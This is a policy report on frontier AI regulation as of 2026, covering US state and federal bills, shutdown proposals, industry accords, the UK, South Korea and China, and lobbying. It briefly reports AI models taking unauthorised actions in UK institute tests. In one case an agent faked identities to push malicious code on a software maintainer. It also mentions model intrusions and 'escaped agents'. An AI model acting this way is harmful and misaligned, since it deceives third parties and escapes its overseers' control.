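| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, in part |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
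| Yearly audit in the act as signed | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

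As of December 2026, California's law is therefore the only one of the three that binds developers, and any effect of New York's or Illinois's so far must come from companies preparing for them. The audits could eventually supply part of the verification that SB 53 lost. But a compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with laws on outside auditors and verification bodies.

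### Federal orders, for and against regulation

The federal government had a reporting rule for frontier models before any state did. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national security. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

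Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

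A president cannot repeal a state law, and neither the order nor the March framework is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed another way to override state laws. Under its draft policy statement, federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

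Federal pressure can still affect state law without a court ruling. Colorado's act dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophe. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law.

Utah is a closer parallel to California. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and required published safety plans and 15-day incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then failed in the Senate, and the letter was a likely cause, given its timing and strength. Fiefia later won a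 seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the proposal.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that for three years would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors then split the package into separate bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

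The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It takes most of its vocabulary and many of its duties from SB 53. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test, over the past 36 months for money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
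| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Counting development spending would cover most of the well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses, though a start-up with almost no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to each company. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute and money but could not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

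The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The licensed bodies, called independent verification organisations, would have the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is closer to SB 1047's rule against unreasonable risk than anything in the state laws. It could also be lenient, because the bill gives no method for comparing benefits with risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases and add trillions to the economy could argue that a considerable risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

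Verification organisations would report at least every six months to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad result. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that the risk is imminent and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

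No state law contains a power like this, and the power would extend to unreleased models. But the secretary of commerce serves under the president, and a president who considers the danger a hoax might never want it used. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would give developers some protection from improvised restrictions.

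In exchange for these duties, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the statutes the clause targeted. The bill does not define "new", so a state could argue in court that its older duties survive.

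Under the bill, California's rules on frameworks could also lapse months before the federal ones began. Developers would have a year or more to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, but the preemption clause has no delay of its own.

Trahan changed her position on preemption after the midterm elections. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but probably not the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override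 a veto by Trump.

### Shutdown orders and a ban

Other members of Congress want powers that the FRONTIER Act lacks or puts elsewhere.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or slowdown; require companies to be able to carry it out | Introduced on 23 July; not passed |
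| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Permanently prohibit developing or deploying it | Announced on 3 September; not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Have a federal standards agency write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced on 9 September; not passed |
| Revised Senate safety bill (Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz) | Make companies legally responsible for reducing harm from their models, according to drafts | Under revision in September; not passed |

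The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the shutdown requirement that California dropped with SB 1047. Leading AI companies would have to report incidents and be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The practical argument for the bill is that an official order does little if the company has no tested way to carry it out. A shutdown system could stop a model running on the developer's own computers, but not copies that someone had stolen or that the model had made elsewhere.

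Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence that would go much further than any enacted law. Their summary, quoted by WLRN, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Their announcement also called for a temporary pause in advanced AI development. A ban would avoid having to judge safeguards for a system that nobody knows how to control. But the definition would be hard to apply, because AI already exceeds people at many tasks and falls short at others. A developer would also need to know before training whether a new model would meet it.

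### The White House accord

While these bills waited, the Trump administration relied on voluntary agreements. Its scheme for reviewing models, agreed in the summer, depends on a framework that the White House showed to companies but did not publish. Trahan objected that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Smaller developers had a commercial reason to object, because companies that have seen the rules can prepare for them.

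On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways
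- have an internal team check that these controls work
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). AP names Sam Altman, but he gave a speech at an OpenAI event that day, so Brockman seems more likely.

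On paper, the accord covers matters that SB 53 does not. It commits companies to outside audits that are not limited to checking whether a company follows its own framework, and it makes a board committee responsible for fixing problems. But none of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything or report to the government. The accord has no penalties or deadlines and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could hire a sympathetic auditor, share the report only with its board and still meet its commitments.

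Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", but the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as leaving open tougher federal rules. Legislators can use the accord to argue for such rules, because the six companies have already said they regard such controls as critical to safety whether or not a law requires them.

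### The argument over one national rule

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, told a panel on 1 December that the important thing is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach", and that preemption is not a goal in itself. His main reasons, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, are that states may define AI products differently or make conflicting demands, and that compliance weighs most heavily on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from states where it is difficult.

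The association's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those bills cover all kinds of AI, and very few concern catastrophic risk.

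Obernolte makes a narrower case. He wants "clear rules of the road" for the largest developers, along with protection from catastrophic risk, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The effects of an accident with a frontier model would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and testing centres that no state can match. Even California accepts part of this reasoning. SB 53 stops its cities and counties from writing rival rules for frontier models, and lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise suitable federal rules.

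State laws conflict much less on frontier models than on AI in general. Levi and colleagues call the Illinois law part of an "emerging patchwork", but two other law firms reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine described the three state laws as a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called them "essentially a national framework". The second view fits the texts better, because a developer can write one framework for all three states, meet the shortest reporting deadline and commission one audit. Small businesses do not train models above 10^26 operations, so their compliance costs are not an argument against these three laws. Laws in more states could still create real conflicts, particularly if they adopt different definitions or audit rules.

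Defenders of state action argue first that Congress has failed to act. Fiefia told the panel that this was why states had stepped in, and he called them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide a federal law. SB 53 supports his point, since the FRONTIER Act copied much of it. He also criticized the proposed three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use such a clause in court to strike down other state measures.

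Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He is more concerned with keeping state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His disagreement with Obernolte over frontier models is therefore partly about whether states should give up their laws before a federal law is working.

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, said Congress should find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary constitutional rules. Trahan's floor would come close to this, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want, because a state could always add stricter duties. Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". That is easy for deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but harder when a state law makes companies publish more and a federal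 law gives officials more confidential information.

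## The United Kingdom, China, South Korea and international pledges

Britain brought governments together to discuss catastrophic AI risk in 2023, but it still has no law on frontier models. South Korea has one, with small fines. China checks AI services before the public can use them, but mostly for dangers other than catastrophic risk. Companies and governments have also signed several international pledges. The consequences for developers that do not comply vary widely.

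| Instrument | Main safety demand | If a developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Let the institute test models before release | No legal penalty |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful systems | The ministry can order a correction; ignoring the order can cost up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Pass a security assessment before a public launch | Regulators can order changes or suspend the service |
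| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guard against misuse and loss of control | No penalty of its own |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Allow outside testing and share warnings | Bad publicity |

### Britain's testing institute

Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to run these tests. The institute could hire researchers and start testing without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, so Britain could respond quickly to a problem that officials did not yet understand well.

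The agreement was voluntary, and some companies were slow to honour it. Computer Weekly reported that a House of Commons committee was concerned by accounts that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Access had improved by July 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

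The institute can also test models more aggressively than an ordinary customer could. In late July it ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created false identities online and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The tests produced evidence that did not come from the developers, but they exposed outsiders to some risk.

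Access to frontier models depends on the US government as well as on the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining these models. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Testing resumed after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

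The institute also cannot order a company to act on its findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. A developer that refused to cooperate would lose some free expert testing and probably some goodwill, but it could still sell its model in Britain.

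### What became of the British bill

The Labour government elected in July 2024 at first agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to give the institute a basis in statute.

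Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that no such bill appeared under Keir Starmer and that his successor, Andy Burnham, has not introduced one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed his own bill to ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI able to cause serious damage to the country's security. The bill does not have the government's backing, and bills without it rarely become law.

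In early December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest explanation of why the government has held back from legislating. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that he was responding to a suggestion by the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, that developers must allow independent tests. Reynolds told the BBC that American companies build the most advanced models and Chinese companies follow some time later. He argued that regulation is useless if there is "no one to regulate", and that a British law forcing these companies to accept testing might lead them to withhold their models from the country.

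Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier-model law, so its 7 percent must have another explanation. The EU has such a law, along with many other digital rules, and its figure is only four points higher. These figures do not suggest that Britain would lose most of its access to models if it required testing, though Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a market of its size. Australia, which also relies on foreign models, announced in November that it would make independent evaluation and incident reporting compulsory, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

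Many British MPs want to go further than the government. The business committee called for an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause risky training, ban a model's deployment or suspend a service. Developers had told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

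The committee wants to keep the regulator separate from the institute. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Giving the institute enforcement powers would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Companies might also show less to testers who could punish them.

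### The cybersecurity bill

The government is instead adding some AI provisions to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy, water and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled an amendment on AI security incidents on 19 October, and detailed rules and an industry consultation are to follow.

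Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give the government. Smith reads it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier.

Jack Miller of the security firm HelmGuard describes a much narrower power in *Cyber security*. Miller says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both writers want something from the bill. Smith worries about losing access to foreign models, and Miller wants companies to monitor their agents more closely.

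The two readings may be compatible if the clause gives ministers wide powers but the first rules make little use of them. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the government's plans more sharply a week before the amendment. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not to AI companies.

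On 30 November Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a national AI law, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts making these checks might work inside the companies. He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

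He hopes the G20 countries will agree to these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. He conceded that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Three years after Bletchley, Britain has more expertise and money for testing, but it still depends on companies' consent.

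### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it deals with support for the industry, labels for AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as health care and lending.

Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree that implements the act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as California's. It also adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights, so a model can exceed the compute threshold without falling under the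 safety duties.

The ministry can investigate a developer that neglects these duties and order it to stop or correct the violation. It can impose a fine, of up to 30 million won, only if the developer ignores the order. That is about one-fiftieth of the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it would investigate only exceptional cases such as those involving deaths. Ordinary enforcement is therefore unlikely before late January 2027.

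The light penalties fit the act's other purpose, which is to promote AI development. Its full title refers to both the development of AI and the establishment of trust in it, and South Korea wants domestic companies such as Naver to compete with American and Chinese developers. The duty to report to the ministry could still matter to a large foreign company, because an official order is more embarrassing than a small fine.

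### China

Chinese officials have written about the same catastrophic dangers as Western officials, but mostly in guidance. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses the misuse of AI for weapons and the possibility of AI escaping human control. A second version, published a year later, gave loss of control more prominence. The framework influences later standards and recommends precautions to developers, but it sets no penalty for ignoring its recommendations.

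The binding rules grew out of China's existing controls on the internet. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can order a provider to correct violations and can suspend its service if it refuses. These requirements and powers give officials much more control over a launch than any US state has under its frontier-model law.

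The assessment focuses on the answers a service gives its users. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks, including threats to state power and national unity, discrimination, commercial violations and inaccurate answers. The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because regulators rely on such tests to decide whether a service can launch.

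A test of this kind can catch a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers or explains how to commit a crime, but it is much less suited to finding out whether an agent would evade its developer's control. The interim measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal deployment. China therefore has strong powers over release but uses them mainly to control content.

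### Pledges by companies and governments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were the most specific international pledges. The 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to produce safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

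*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. Mistral AI and Zhipu had signed the commitments but were not among the twelve. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. None of the companies that missed the deadline faced a penalty.

Even when a company has published a framework, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The researchers add that even under SB 53, it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework.

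The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives outsiders less to check. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could delay outside testing for years without clearly breaking its word.

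Later that month UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His request does not bind any government or developer. Countries would have to negotiate the framework and then enforce it at home. The United States and China would be the most important participants because most of the leading developers are based there.

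### Technical standards

International standards are voluntary too, and few deal directly with catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and reviewing risks regularly. An auditor can certify a company that meets the standard and withdraw the certificate later, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

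The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed severe risks more directly. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk companies should manage. NIST has also drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Companies face no penalty under either document. But SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to follow NIST's guidance could be fined if it does not.

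## How developers and campaign groups influence the rules

The companies that must follow these laws help to write them, and so do campaign groups that want stricter ones. Legislators would find it hard to exclude the companies, because few outsiders know how to train and test the newest models. But a company's advice usually serves its own interests too.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 policy experts in early 2024 how the industry influences AI policy, mainly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Their answers and later events point to five main channels:

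- Expertise. Legislative offices have few technical staff, and companies sometimes help to pay for such posts. Companies also decide what to reveal about their own models.
- Existing practice. A company publishes a safety policy, and legislators use it as the starting point for a law. The experts' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, an early safety framework.
- Direct lobbying. Industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.
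- Election spending. Companies and their executives pay for advertisements for or against candidates.
- Threats to withdraw products. In 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and later took this back. Britain's worry about losing access to American models suggests that a government may weigh this possibility without an explicit threat.

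Experts brought up agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13 and donations in only four. Donations would probably rank higher now, after the 2026 elections.

### Lobbying on the EU's model rules

The EU's negotiations in 2023 are unusually well documented, because campaigners obtained companies' position papers through freedom of information requests. In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered that year by mid-October. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group later put the corporate share of the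 Commission's meetings for 2023 at 78 percent (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024).

Meetings measure access, not influence. A better test is to compare what the companies requested with what the Act now requires.

| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Put the duties on firms that use a model for something risky, not on its maker | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Makers have duties, whatever the use |
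| Regulate only the most capable models | Google | The heaviest duties cover only these models |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Testing is compulsory, but outsiders need not do it |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Research and testing before sale are exempt |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Makers must publish a summary of training content |

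The companies lost on copyright and on the main question of whether to regulate models at all, but they did better on details. The research exemption matters today because OpenAI and Anthropic may rely on it if the Commission takes action over their escaped agents.

Others wanted some of the same changes, so the table does not prove that lobbying caused them. The US government, for example, suggested in August 2023 that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, but did not get what it wanted on copyright. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November 2023 that the largest technology companies had mostly prevented the necessary requirements for models, but negotiators agreed on duties for models a few weeks later.

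European start-ups may have had more influence than the American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that lobbying by Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha was decisive. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that opposed the rules.

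Lobbying continued after the Act passed. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the Code of Practice.

### Campaign groups and the California bills

The Future of Life Institute began pressing the EU to regulate general-purpose AI systems in 2021, before most companies paid attention to the question. Groups like it have far fewer lobbyists than the industry, but they can make proposals early, which Kingdon's work suggests is a considerable advantage.

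Campaigners went further in California, where outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, help to draft it and seek votes for it. The companies were responding to a bill, SB 1047, that their critics had helped to write. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and Encode, a group founded by young activists.

OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to punish a company before its model had caused harm, and they made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have fallen under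 the bill, supported it.

Newsom's veto pleased the bill's opponents, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced him. One of his stated objections was that the bill ignored smaller models, and the industry had little desire for him to act on that.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom, warning about the cost of state rules for small companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom had signed it.

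### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted companies to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

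The first request closely matches what OpenAI's own models had done to Hugging Face a month earlier, so that intrusion is the most likely reason for the timing. OpenAI may also have had other motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, says the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules came to cover more companies. He adds that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had used the same reasoning in its 2025 letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

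Kimura's objection is weak if the new duties apply only above SB 53's revenue threshold. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by making the request, because it was already tightening security on its own models and California's legislature had only days left in its session.

OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that Congress eventually turns into a national standard. The company also backed the New York and Illinois laws, so its support for regulation goes beyond one post. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the request because many policymakers do not yet realise that a model can be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now seeking regulation had tried to overturn most state AI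 laws less than a year earlier.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Of the leading AI developers, Anthropic had for years been the most willing to accept regulation. In 2025 it lobbied members of Congress against overriding state AI laws, which annoyed White House officials (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald.

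Many of its allies were therefore surprised on 16 October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how the bill would work:

1. Developers write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department.
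2. Evaluators registered with the department examine the companies and their models. The companies may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
3. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the department within 72 hours.
4. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal official may do so.

The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, collected critics' reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin wrote that the bill would leave people less protected than they are now. It appeared to stop state courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe, and it made a federal order very hard to get. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, noted that the draft was weaker than the framework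 Anthropic had published in June. He argued that, by Anthropic's own standard, it should not override any state law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for writing one at all. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write further rules and less power to stop a model in an emergency. He also criticised the lack of licences for evaluators, who might compete for customers by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

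Bullock also offered the best defence of the limits on emergency orders, which is that a president who disliked a company could abuse a broad power to shut down its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But that history does not explain why the draft restricted the states or left out licences for evaluators.

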